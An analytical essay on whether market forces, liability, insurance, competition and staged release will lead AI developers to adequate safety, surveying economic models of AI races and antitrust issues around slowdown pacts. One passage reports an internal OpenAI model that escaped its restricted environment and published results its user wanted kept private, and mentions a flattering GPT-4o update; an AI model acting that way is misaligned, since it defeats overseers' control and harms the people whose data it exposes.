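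The people harmed by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, were often not its customers. Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used Grok to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualized images. Regulators in Britain and California opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. xAI first limited the image tool on X to paying subscribers, which on its own would have made the harm more profitable. On January 14, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. A woman whose pictures users had altered sued xAI the next day, and a class action followed. Because the main restrictions came before these suits, government pressure seems a more likely cause than the courts.

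### What insurers will cover

Insurers have a financial reason to estimate the risks of AI correctly, so what they will cover is informative. Many have been cautious. In 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked state regulators to approve AI exclusions. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. Other insurers sell specialist cover. For several years Munich Re has insured companies against AI systems that perform worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering a policy for such failures through insurers at Lloyd's of London.

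The amounts insured are small compared with the largest possible losses. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, although one of the newspaper's sources said the figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover 0.03% of a $1 trillion loss. In the earlier example, a fair premium for that much cover would be $3 million. Halving the risk would save the developer $1.5 million in premiums, far less than the $1 billion it would cost.

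AI is hard to insure partly because many customers depend on the same few models. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a limit of $10 million and a 1% chance of a full claim. If the failures are independent, the insurer expects 10 claims and will almost never see more than 20, which would cost $200 million. But if one faulty update can make every customer's system fail together, all 1,000 could claim at once, for $10 billion. The average loss may be the same in both cases, but the insurer needs far more capital to survive the second.

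A business that loses its cover to an exclusion has to bear the loss itself, use AI more carefully or persuade the developer to accept responsibility by contract. Such a contract can push some of the cost back to the developer without any new law. A stranger harmed by the business has no contract to negotiate, and she may get nothing if the business is uninsured and poor.

### Governance through markets

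Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, make the most developed case for using such pressures deliberately. They think that insurers, auditors, large buyers and investors could offer cheaper capital and better contracts to developers that reduce risk, and that competitors would then copy those developers. They also want governments and researchers to standardize what developers disclose, such as how much computing power they use for safety work and what their adversarial tests find. They don't claim that markets alone can protect society.

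The strongest evidence Tomei and colleagues give for private incentives is that AI providers have offered customers unlimited indemnities, promises to cover certain losses, to keep sales up. When a customer can insist on such a promise, the provider pays for the harm it covers. They also see cyber insurance as a precedent, because insurers charge companies with poor security more or refuse to cover them.

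Their formula for the value of an AI investment shows the limit of the approach:

risk-adjusted value = *E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*).

*E*(*X*) is the investor's expected return and *σ*(*X*) measures how much the return varies. In this formula, *λ* is the investor's dislike of risk, not the probability that a system is unsafe. If a project has an expected return of $200 million and a standard deviation of $100 million, an investor with a *λ* of 0.5 values it at $150 million. Now add a 1% chance of $10 billion in harm to strangers who will never sue. This adds $100 million to society's expected loss, but the project is still worth $150 million to the investor. Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that the expected return leaves out such harm unless someone explicitly includes it. Better disclosure would help investors calculate their own returns more accurately, but it would not make them pay for the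 harm.

The paper's case studies unevenly support the claim that the cost of harm returns to the developer. Owners of commercial buildings installed new roofs and made other improvements when insurers raised their premiums, but they were protecting their own property. Zoom hired outside security firms after its weak encryption became a public problem during the pandemic, a good example of a company responding to its users.

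BP is a better test, because the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 harmed many people who weren't its customers. Tomei and colleagues report that the company paid $65 billion in cleanup costs and settlements and that its market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. They credit investors' due diligence with the improvements in safety and governance that followed. But those investors had failed to prevent the disaster, and shareholders bore the cost of the damage mainly because governments and courts made BP pay, which it was large enough to do. Tomei and colleagues also cite spending on renewable energy as a result, which may have been sensible but doesn't show that BP drilled more safely.

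Procurement is the most promising of Tomei and colleagues' four methods for protecting third parties, because a government can demand safeguards on behalf of people who aren't party to the contract. The US military, with an annual budget of $916 billion, already imposes security standards on its suppliers. A developer that wanted military contracts might apply the same safeguards to everything it sold. Tomei and colleagues warn that the cost of compliance can keep smaller firms out. A buyer that uses its power this way is also acting as a regulator, although it gets compliance by offering contracts instead of threatening fines.

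## Whether competition rewards early release

A developer that bears the cost of its failures can still release too early if waiting would mean losing customers to a rival. The market claim therefore needs its fourth premise, that competition does not reward haste. This depends largely on the first-mover advantage, which can lead to early release even when it is modest. Two companies that would both earn more by waiting may both release early if the first to release can expect to keep 60% or 70% of the market.

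### Two developers with the same choice

Choi and colleagues extend their model of a single developer to two identical firms. Each firm either releases its system in the first period or tests it and releases it in the second. If both sell at the same time, they split the market equally, so each gets half the profit and bears half the liability. If only one firm releases early and its system proves safe, that firm keeps a share *k* of the market when the other enters. The first-mover advantage is *k* − 1/2.

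Rival developers use similar methods, so if one system is unsafe, the other is more likely to be unsafe too. The model measures this similarity with a correlation *ρ*, which is 0 if the two risks are independent and 1 if the systems are always both safe or both unsafe. The probability that both are safe is

(1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*).

The simplest case is a test that catches every unsafe system. An early release then reveals nothing that the test wouldn't, so if selling in the first period loses money on average, the firms earn the most in total when both wait. A firm that breaks the joint wait accepts that loss in return for a larger share of the later market. The larger share is worth something only if both systems are safe, because otherwise there is no rival to share with or no product to sell. The firm therefore releases early if

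*λL* − (1 − *λ*) < *δ* × [(1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*)] × (*k* − 1/2).

Suppose the risk is 20%, the liability is $4.4 billion, the two periods are weighted equally and the correlation is 0.5. As before, a safe system earns $1 billion per period for a developer that has the market to itself. The expected loss in the first period is $80 million, and the probability that both systems are safe is 72%. If the first mover keeps 60% of the market, its gain from moving first is $72 million, which is too little to cover the loss. If it keeps 70%, the gain is $144 million. The table shows each firm's expected profit over both periods, in millions of dollars.

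| What the firm does | First mover keeps 60% | First mover keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Waits, and so does its rival | 440 | 440 |
| Releases early while its rival waits | 432 | 504 |
| Waits while its rival releases early | 368 | 296 |
| Releases early, and so does its rival | 400 | 400 |

At 70%, each firm earns more by releasing early whatever the other does, so both release early and each earns $400 million instead of the $440 million it would earn if both waited. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. The race costs the two firms $80 million in total. It costs society $2.4 billion, based on the earlier figures for harm ($20 billion) and buyers' gains ($1 billion per period).

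If the first mover keeps 60% of the market, neither firm would break a joint wait, because it would earn $432 million by releasing early and $440 million by waiting. But a firm that expects its rival to release early earns more by doing the same. Choi and colleagues attribute this kind of race to the "fear of missing out". Both firms would prefer to wait, but a mistaken belief about the other's plans is enough to start a race. With these numbers, a race is possible once the first mover keeps more than about 56% of the market, and certain above about 61%.

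The fear of missing out depends on assuming that a firm with half the customers does half the harm. That assumption fits harms such as bad advice better than a catastrophe that a single user could cause. If an unsafe system did the same damage however few people used it, each firm would expect to lose $40 million when both released early. Only one of them would then release early, even with a 70% share at stake.

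In this example, competition also adds less to the problem than low liability does. The next table shows the highest risk at which firms skip a perfect test, assuming the first mover keeps 70%. Society would want the test at any risk above 9.1%.

| Market | Liability of $4.4 billion | Liability of $10 billion |
|---|---|---|
| One firm | 18.5% | 9.1% |
| Two firms, early release certain | 21.1% | 10.6% |
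| Two firms, early release possible | 23.5% | 12.1% |

Low liability doubles a single firm's threshold, and the presence of a rival raises it by another three to five percentage points. Raising liability to $10 billion, the ideal amount for a single firm, removes most of the excess. At a risk of 10%, two firms would still race, even though they and everyone else would be better off on average if both waited.

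Similar technologies make a race more likely because they make it more likely that both systems are safe. If a rival's system will fail its test, a firm will have the later market to itself anyway, so it gains nothing by arriving first. In the example, going from independent to identical risks only lowers the share at which a race becomes certain from 62.5% to 60%. But if the risk were 50%, the same change would double the chance that both systems are safe, from 25% to 50%, and so double the gain from moving first.

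### When each firm waits for the other

Similarity between systems can also lead firms to delay release. If two systems have the same flaws and tests are unreliable, each firm can learn about its own system by watching the other's release. Suppose the risk is 25%, the systems are identical, and a test catches three quarters of unsafe ones. Liability is again $4.4 billion, and the first mover keeps 60%. A firm that releases alone expects to earn $100 million, while its rival watches the result and expects $300 million. If both release early, each earns $200 million, and if both wait, each earns about $134 million. Each firm does better by waiting whatever the other does, so both wait and earn $269 million in total, instead of the $400 million they would have earned by both releasing early.

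Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry and treat it as a failure of competition, judged by the firms' joint profit. It can still happen to benefit society. In this example, an early release would benefit society only if the potential harm were below about $10.7 billion. If the harm were $20 billion, the firms' reluctance to go first would prevent a worse outcome, though shelving the systems altogether would be better still for society.

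Better tests make this kind of waiting less likely, and so can make a race more likely, because a firm with a good test doesn't need to learn from its rival's experience. Choi and colleagues also find that as the risk rises, racing gives way to excessive waiting, and then to a range in which no firm would release early with or without competition. But they work out this pattern only for risks above 50% and a liability equal to one period's profit. The pattern illustrates how the forces interact, but it can't be used to estimate how risky a real release must be before competition delays it instead of speeding it up.

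### Speed against safety

A firm can also move faster by spending less on safety. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) modeled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. If there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and a loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. In a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

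Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than *s* − *d*, and would then expect to earn about that much. If it lets the leader win, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will therefore overtake if *s* is greater than *d*/*e*, so the leader can't be safer than that without losing. With a lead of 0.2 and an *e* of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. Doubling the lead reduces the chance to 20%, and if the teams are level, safety falls to zero. Adding teams can also increase the danger.

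*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. With more firms, the industry puts a larger share of its resources into speed, and the risk of doom rises.

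Becoming faster raises a firm's chance of winning by a larger percentage when it has more rivals. In a simple contest, each firm's chance equals its share of the industry's total speed. If one of *n* equal firms becomes 1% faster, its chance rises by about (1 − 1/*n*)%. A firm with no rivals gains nothing, one of two gains 0.5%, and one of ten gains 0.9%. Each firm in a crowded industry is also less likely to build the system that matters, so its own safety spending protects it less.

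Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when the number of firms exceeds a critical level, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. The reason, Dziuda said in an article by the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), is that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it might as well try to win.

A company can have reason to join a race to build AGI even if it would prefer that nobody built it. Suppose two companies would each gain $200 billion from building AGI first if no disaster follows, and each would count a disaster as a $500 billion loss, whoever caused it. The chance of disaster is 30% if one company builds AGI alone and 40% if both race. A company building alone would expect to lose $10 billion (0.7 × 200 − 0.3 × 500). But if its rival is already building, it would expect to lose $150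 billion by staying out and $140 billion by joining with an even chance of winning, so it joins.

In this example, a company that could bind itself to stay out would stop the race, because its rival would have nothing to gain from building alone. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues similarly find that when one firm credibly commits to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. A promise the firm could quietly break would not have this effect.

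Commitment doesn't always work so well. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models *N* developers that each choose how much computing power to spend on making AI more capable. When one of them slows slightly, the others slow down only if the prize for leadership is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times what each developer would be worth without the prize. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two developers the condition is always met. With three, the prize must be more than three times what each would otherwise be worth, and with five, more than fifteen times.

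Gan also separates the appeal of the prize from the harm that developers don't bear themselves. In an example with three developers, the race takes 18 months to go from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Change to the example | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| One developer slows to the pace of the common rule below | 57% |
| Each developer counts all the danger its own research adds | 33% |
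| Speed no longer affects who wins the prize | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace that maximizes joint profit | 6% |

Removing either cause of the race helps far more than one developer's restraint. But the example doesn't measure how strong the prize is in reality, because Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and sets the strength of the contest to reproduce that speed. If the chance of catastrophe in the race is 25% instead, the risk developers don't bear explains, on average, slightly more of the gap between racing and the common rule than the prize does. This result is closer to the example based on Choi and colleagues, in which low liability mattered more than rivalry.

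Subsidizing careful AI developers can make the industry less safe. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that divide their spending between safety and performance. In the model, a subsidy usually makes the industry safer if the recipient is much more concerned about safety than its rivals. If the recipient is only somewhat more concerned, the subsidy often makes the industry less safe, because the recipient can spend part of the money on performance and its rivals may cut safety to keep up.

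Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that giving every firm more resources of any kind always brings AGI sooner, but can also make it safer in an industry with few firms, because the firms then have enough for both speed and safety. Limits on computing power could therefore do harm when there are few firms, but help when there are many.

### How large is the first-mover advantage?

None of these models measures how much market share a developer gains by releasing early. Choi and colleagues give several reasons to expect early releasers to have an advantage. Users' questions and corrections help a developer improve its model, which attracts more users. An assistant that has learned someone's habits is inconvenient to replace. The rising cost of training may also leave room for only a few firms.

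Hagiu and Wright argue that the advantage from data can be weak if rivals can obtain the same data or if a model soon stops improving with more of it. Customers can switch when a better model appears, and businesses that connect their software to several models can do so quickly.

The history of Anthropic and OpenAI partly supports both sides. Amodei thinks holding back Claude in 2022 hurt Anthropic commercially. But Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that in the summer of 2026 both companies filed confidentially to go public, at valuations of $1 trillion or more, so OpenAI's early lead evidently didn't shut Anthropic out. However, one company's survival can't show that waiting does little commercial harm, and companies that waited and failed are harder to notice.

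If rivals catch up within months, a company keeps little advantage from releasing first, which supports the claim that markets will find the right level of safety. But in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a narrow lead is dangerous because the leader could lose it by taking time to be careful. A narrow lead reduces the pressure to rush when companies compete for customers who can switch later, but increases it when only one company can ever win the prize.

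Price competition, like monopoly, can weaken a race by reducing the prize. In Choi and colleagues' model, if sharing the market halved the firms' combined profit, the gain from keeping 70% would fall from $144 million to $72 million. Neither firm would then break a joint wait if doing so cost $80 million. A monopolist, however, can charge more, and it still releases too early if it pays for too little of the harm. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only in some circumstances.

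According to Clubic, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg responded to calls for a slowdown by saying that developers have a strong incentive to correct their models' behavior, because consumers will never buy a dangerous product. That doesn't explain why a company would wait when a rival is about to release and the danger is hidden or falls on people other than its customers.

### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

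Some critics accept that companies are racing but deny that self-interest forces them to. The table illustrates their argument by varying the loss from a disaster in the earlier example of two companies building AGI. It gives each company's expected result in billions of dollars, which is zero if both hold back.

| Loss to each company in a disaster | Builds alone | Holds back while the rival builds | Both race | Best choice |
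|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | +20 | −120 | −100 | Always race |
| 500 | −10 | −150 | −140 | Do what the rival does |
| 1,000 | −160 | −300 | −340 | Always hold back |

Only the first row is a prisoner's dilemma. In the second, the companies need to trust each other, and in the third they don't need to. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that the losing side's AI could also cause the disaster, in which case the only stable outcome can be for both sides to hold back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race and that supporters of racing may overestimate its rewards.

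*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes the opposite, that even an enormous catastrophe doesn't deter anyone. Its argument is that if everyone suffers the same loss whoever acts first, the loss cancels out when a company compares going first with going second. That holds if the company can't affect the chance of disaster. In the table, joining a rival's race raises the chance from 30% to 40%, so a large enough loss does deter a company from joining. If the chance stayed at 30%, joining would be worth another $70 billion however bad the disaster.

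*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) provides the most detailed support for voluntary restraint. In its model, two firms continually adjust how fast they develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed, slower speed. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms race. When it is high, they keep pace with safety research without government intervention. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome is possible.

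The risk has to be very high, though, before firms prefer to slow down. In a simple version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, suppose profits grow by 20% a year if both firms race and by 10% if both keep pace with safety research. The firms then prefer that both race unless racing brings a risk of disaster of more than about 10% a year. Anyone outside the companies would want them to slow down at a much lower risk. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would restrain themselves more readily if they also cared about society's losses.

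They also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can gain a larger lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found instead that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. Their teams choose only once, so learning that a rival is close can only push them to take more risks, whereas firms that keep adjusting can punish a rival that cheats. The type of information also matters. *Information Hazards in AI Races* cites research in which developers who overestimate a rival take more risks, and other work in which developers who learn they are far behind give up, which makes the race safer.

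### Safety agreements and antitrust law

If companies would all prefer to wait, the simplest solution is to agree to wait. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat a joint slowdown as an agreement to limit output or innovation, and that existing legal protections for joint research cover such an agreement only partly.

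The problem became urgent in September 2026, when Amodei called for the industry to slow down and wrote that some of the necessary conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later, Sam Altman replied that OpenAI would not wait for one. On September 18, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok, alleging that they had agreed to improve their products more slowly. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies on public statements and press reports and doesn't allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew their conduct was legally risky.

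Officials have shown little enthusiasm for an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Justice Department, suggested that existing law leaves room for cooperation on safety and invited developers to bring him specific concerns. In late September his department was reportedly considering new guidance. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

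Guidance would likely follow a 2014 statement in which the two agencies said that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break the law. By analogy, developers could probably tell one another about weaknesses in their models, attempted misuse and ways to prevent it. Talks about release dates, capabilities or spending on training are much riskier. Guidance covers only what the agencies intend to enforce, so customers or states could still sue.

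In the two-firm example, any voluntary agreement to wait would help society. With a liability of $4.4 billion, the firms would agree to wait only when the risk was above 18.5%, while waiting would benefit society whenever the risk was above 9.1%. But the example leaves out price competition and older products. Real companies could use a slowdown to save on training and to sell existing models for longer at higher prices. US courts are wary of companies using safety to justify such agreements. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public.

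Lawyers disagree about how far this reasoning applies to a catastrophe. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements that prevent a catastrophe are lawful because they increase output in the end. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies made a mistake by talking about slowing down at all, and that they could have proposed common safety procedures, with later releases as a side effect.

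Competitors can also agree to be less safe. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, while working together on technology to reduce emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. An exemption for AI developers would need to allow agreements on a minimum level of safety but not on a maximum.

A government could instead set the same limits for every company, without the companies having to agree. In the Harris School's article, Bueno de Mesquita suggests that some firms call for regulation because common rules would relieve them of the pressure to match less careful rivals. Ferguson suspects that they want protection from new competitors, and the firms' public statements fit both explanations equally well.

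## Whether mistakes can be corrected after release

Even if competition pushes developers to release systems early, finding and repairing faults quickly may keep the damage small. This is the fifth premise of the market claim. Developers often go further and argue that release makes AI safer, because some faults appear only in use.

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this argument on steady progress. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden leap, so it treated early models with more caution than they seemed to need and at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator. It now expects a series of gradually better systems, with developers learning from each one how to make the next one safe. It calls this approach iterative deployment. Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman as saying that the only appropriate way to address the risks is "to ship product and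 learn".

Lessons from a weak model help with a stronger one only if the two fail in similar ways. OpenAI accepts that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also accepts that a future model's risks may outweigh its benefits. It might then give access only to trusted users, or release only things the model helped make.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) gives an example of learning from use. A limited group at OpenAI tried a model designed to work unaided for long periods, and it misbehaved in ways that the company's tests had not caught. In one case, it spent an hour finding a way out of its restricted environment and then published results that its user wanted kept inside the company. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests and trained the model to remember its instructions for longer. OpenAI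 also added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions and can pause the work. When the company replayed a small set of earlier tasks, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and the company judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

This is good evidence that using a model reveals faults that tests miss. It is weaker evidence for releasing models to the public early, because OpenAI learned all of this without selling the model to anyone.

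### What learning by release requires

A developer can learn safely from release only if someone notices the failures and traces them to the system. The early failures must also be small, and the developer must be able to stop the harm once it knows the cause.

Suppose each failure does *h* dollars of harm and the developer traces a share *r* of failures. On average, 1/*r* failures happen before it has traced one. If *f* failures happen per day and a repair takes *T* days, the expected harm before the repair is

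*h*(1/*r* + *fT*).

If ten failures happen per day, each costs $10,000, the developer traces one in ten and a repair takes five days, the harm before the repair is complete comes to $600,000. A staged release starts with a limited group of users and widens access depending on what the developer learns. Starting with 1% of users would reduce the harm to $105,000, because few failures would happen during the repair. But the developer would wait about 100 days, instead of one, for its first traced failure, and a rival could use that time to win customers.

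Staged release doesn't reduce *h*/*r*, the cost of discovering the fault, which is $100,000 in both cases. The developer will certainly trace a failure that causes a $1 trillion catastrophe, but only after the damage is done. Developers hope that smaller failures with the same cause will come first. That is plausible for a model that ignores restrictions, since it may do so many times before it does serious damage. It is less plausible for a model that could help a terrorist make a weapon, because the first person to succeed may cause a catastrophe.

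The conditions hold to very different degrees in four cases.

| Case | Noticing and tracing failures | Size of early failures | Stopping the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, which runs on the developer's computers | Often possible, because the developer can monitor use | Usually small | The developer can withdraw or change the model |
| Published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Difficult, because others run their own copies | Usually small | Nobody can recall the copies |
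| Habits and dependence among users | Slow, because the harm builds up and has other possible causes | Small for each person | Users may resist, or may have lost skills |
| Single catastrophic failure | Easy, but too late | Enormous | Impossible |

The fifth premise holds best for hosted models, which a developer can withdraw quickly, as OpenAI did with its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But withdrawing a model does not undo what it has already done. Although OpenAI quickly took down the results that its internal model had published, other people had already seen the method and used it in their own work. That method was harmless, but a stolen password or instructions for a weapon would be just as hard to take back.

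When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can offer a repaired version later but can't make anyone switch to it. A user who wants to cause harm can keep the old version and remove its safeguards by further training. OpenAI therefore recommends that developers consider, before publishing a model, how a malicious user could modify it.

Even a hosted model can be hard to withdraw once people depend on it, as OpenAI found when users protested against the retirement of GPT-4o. Companies also have little reason to prevent a harm that users overlook. Guerreiro and colleagues give the example of people who use chatbots to save effort and neglect the long-term effects on their memory and independence. In their model, buyers who ignore such harm still pay the full price, so the developer loses nothing by causing it. The developer's interests then diverge from society's even more than when the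 system harms only other people.

### How fast to adopt a technology that may be harmful

Economists disagree about whether uncertainty is a reason to adopt AI slowly or quickly. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for slow adoption in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, each sector of the economy can replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster but may turn out to be harmful. If the new technology is harmful, some of the sectors using it will be unable to switch back. They suggest that schools, for instance, might be unable to give up chatbots even after it became clear that chatbots harmed learning.

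In the main example, the two technologies start out equally good. The old one improves by 2% a year and the new one by either 2.6% or 3.8%. There is a 20% chance that the new technology is harmful. If it is, a disaster reveals this after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using it cannot switch back to the old one. The yearly harm in each sector is between one and five times the value of what the technology produces there. Each year without a disaster makes a later disaster less likely, so the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and add others as confidence grows. The formula gives the following path.

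| Years without a disaster | Chance that the technology is harmful | Best share of sectors using it, if it improves by 2.6% a year | Best share, if it improves by 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |

After the early years, the economy should adopt the faster-improving technology more slowly, because the harm grows with the technology's power and a short delay gives up little compared with the gains to come. This result depends heavily on how much the distant future counts. Acemoglu and Lensman discount the future by 4% a year, so a permanent harm that grows by 3.8% a year counts as 500 times the first year's harm, compared with about 71 times if it grows by 2.6%. The example therefore supports caution better than it supports any particular number of decades. Acemoglu and Lensman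 also advise interpreting their conclusions carefully.

In this model, companies adopt the technology too fast if they ignore part of the harm. In one version, they count all of the harm in the least dangerous sector but less than half of it in the most dangerous. They would then be using the slower-improving technology in 92% of sectors after 30 years, instead of 29%. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman point out that AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies.

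Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that faster adoption can be better because it reveals harm sooner. In his model, a planner who cares about all benefits and harms chooses how widely to use AI in each of two periods. Suppose full use brings a benefit of 1 per period, and a harmful technology also does damage of 4. If the planner can't learn anything, AI is worth using only when the risk that it is harmful is below 25%.

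Now suppose that full use in the first period reveals any harm, and that the planner can then stop. At a risk of 30%, the first period brings an average loss of 0.2. But there is a 70% chance that the technology is safe and will bring a benefit of 1 in the second period, so the overall expected gain is 0.5. Full use is worthwhile at any risk up to 40%. (A formula in the January 2024 draft gives a higher limit, apparently because of a sign error.)

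The next table shows the best level of use in the first period under different assumptions. "Learning from use" means the chance of discovering a harm equals the level of use as a share of full use. "Learning from research" means scientists discover any harm by the end of the first period, even if nobody uses the technology.

| Risk that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning from use, reversible | Learning from use, irreversible | Learning from research, reversible | Learning from research, irreversible |
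|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 0% |
| 26% | 0% | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| 30% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The two papers differ in how they assume society learns. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that knowledge comes with time, however few sectors use the technology, so society learns by waiting. Gans calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which a society that waits learns nothing. The best policy also depends on whether use can be reversed. If it can't, even a planner who learns only from use should hold back when the risk is 20%. But when the risk is 26%, the same planner should use AI on a limited scale, whereas a planner with no chance to learn should not use it at all.

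Neither assumption fits every AI risk. Acemoglu and Lensman defend theirs by arguing that people can recognize many misuses before a technology is widespread. Experts can, for example, test whether a model gives dangerous advice on biology. But Gans doubts that a laboratory can predict how millions of people will change their behavior. For example, chatbots may make it harder to assess students and so discourage them from working, but may also give them new ways to learn. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that people might learn something from early use, or that early use might increase the risk, and leave both possibilities for later work.

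Waiting for research can be worthwhile even if the research is imperfect. In the example with a 30% risk and reversible use, waiting is better than immediate full use if the research detects more than about 78% of harmful technologies.

Gans's result only partly supports the fifth premise, because his planner stops as soon as the harm becomes known, and a developer might not. A developer that kept the whole benefit of 1 but paid only 0.8, a fifth of the damage, would go on selling a system it knew to be harmful. The ability to correct a mistake therefore protects the public only if the developer bears enough of the cost or someone else can force it to act.

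### Permission in two stages

Guerreiro and colleagues study how a government should regulate release when developers are more optimistic about the risks than the rest of society. They model a limited release as a test and ask how many people should take part.

Suppose a country has a million people, and society expects each user of a new system to cause $100 more harm than benefit. This estimate is uncertain, and learning the truth would be worth $20 million, because everyone could use the system later if it turned out to be safe enough. The chance of learning the truth is the square root of the share of the population that takes part, so each additional user adds less to it than the one before. The last column shows how the test looks to a developer that expects net harm of only $20 per user. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

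| Users in the test | Chance of learning the truth | Expected value of what society learns | Expected net harm during the test | Expected gain for society | Expected gain as the optimistic developer sees it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3% | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 2 | 1 | **1** | 1.8 |
| 250,000 | 50% | 10 | 25 | −15 | **5** |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 20 | 100 | −80 | 0 |

Society would choose a test with 10,000 users. An unregulated developer that ignored the harm to others would sell to everyone. A developer that expected to suffer enough of the harm itself might limit the release voluntarily, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos, but would still include more people than society would choose.

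A natural remedy is to tax the developer for all the harm its system turns out to cause. This works if the developer shares society's view of the risk. But an optimistic developer expects to pay little, so the optimistic developer in the table would still choose 250,000 users even if it had to pay for all the harm. A developer that was sure its system was harmless would ignore the tax.

The government could instead charge developers in advance for the harm that the government expects, so that an optimistic developer couldn't dismiss the bill. The developer would still be too confident that the test would go well and lead to large sales, so it would test on too many people. A further tax could correct this if the government knew exactly how optimistic the developer was. But more pessimistic developers would pay less, so every developer would have a reason to claim to be pessimistic. If the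 government charged all developers the same rate per user, tests would be the right size only on average.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend limiting the number of users. In the first stage, the regulator allows full release if it expects the benefits to exceed the harm, and otherwise limits the number of users in a test, here to 10,000. In the second stage, it uses the test results to decide whether to allow full release or order the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know how optimistic each developer is, because every developer in the model wants at least as many users as the rule allows and will therefore test with the maximum number.

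A harsh enough tax would have the same effect. If the government confiscated the revenue of any developer whose test was the wrong size, developers would comply whatever they believed. So the advantage of the two-stage policy comes from fixing the number of users instead of setting a price for each one. Unlike a tax on realized harm, the two-stage policy also works when developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

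### When the regulator or the test is wrong

The policy reaches the social optimum partly by definition, because Guerreiro and colleagues measure social welfare using the regulator's beliefs. If the optimistic developer is right instead, and each user causes only $20 of net harm, the regulator's limit of 10,000 users brings an expected gain of $1.8 million, when a test with 250,000 would have brought $5 million. If the regulator wrongly believes the figure is $20, it will allow 250,000 users and cause an expected loss of $15 million instead of a gain of $1 million. The policy can't correct either mistake, and in this example misplaced optimism costs five times as much as misplaced pessimism.

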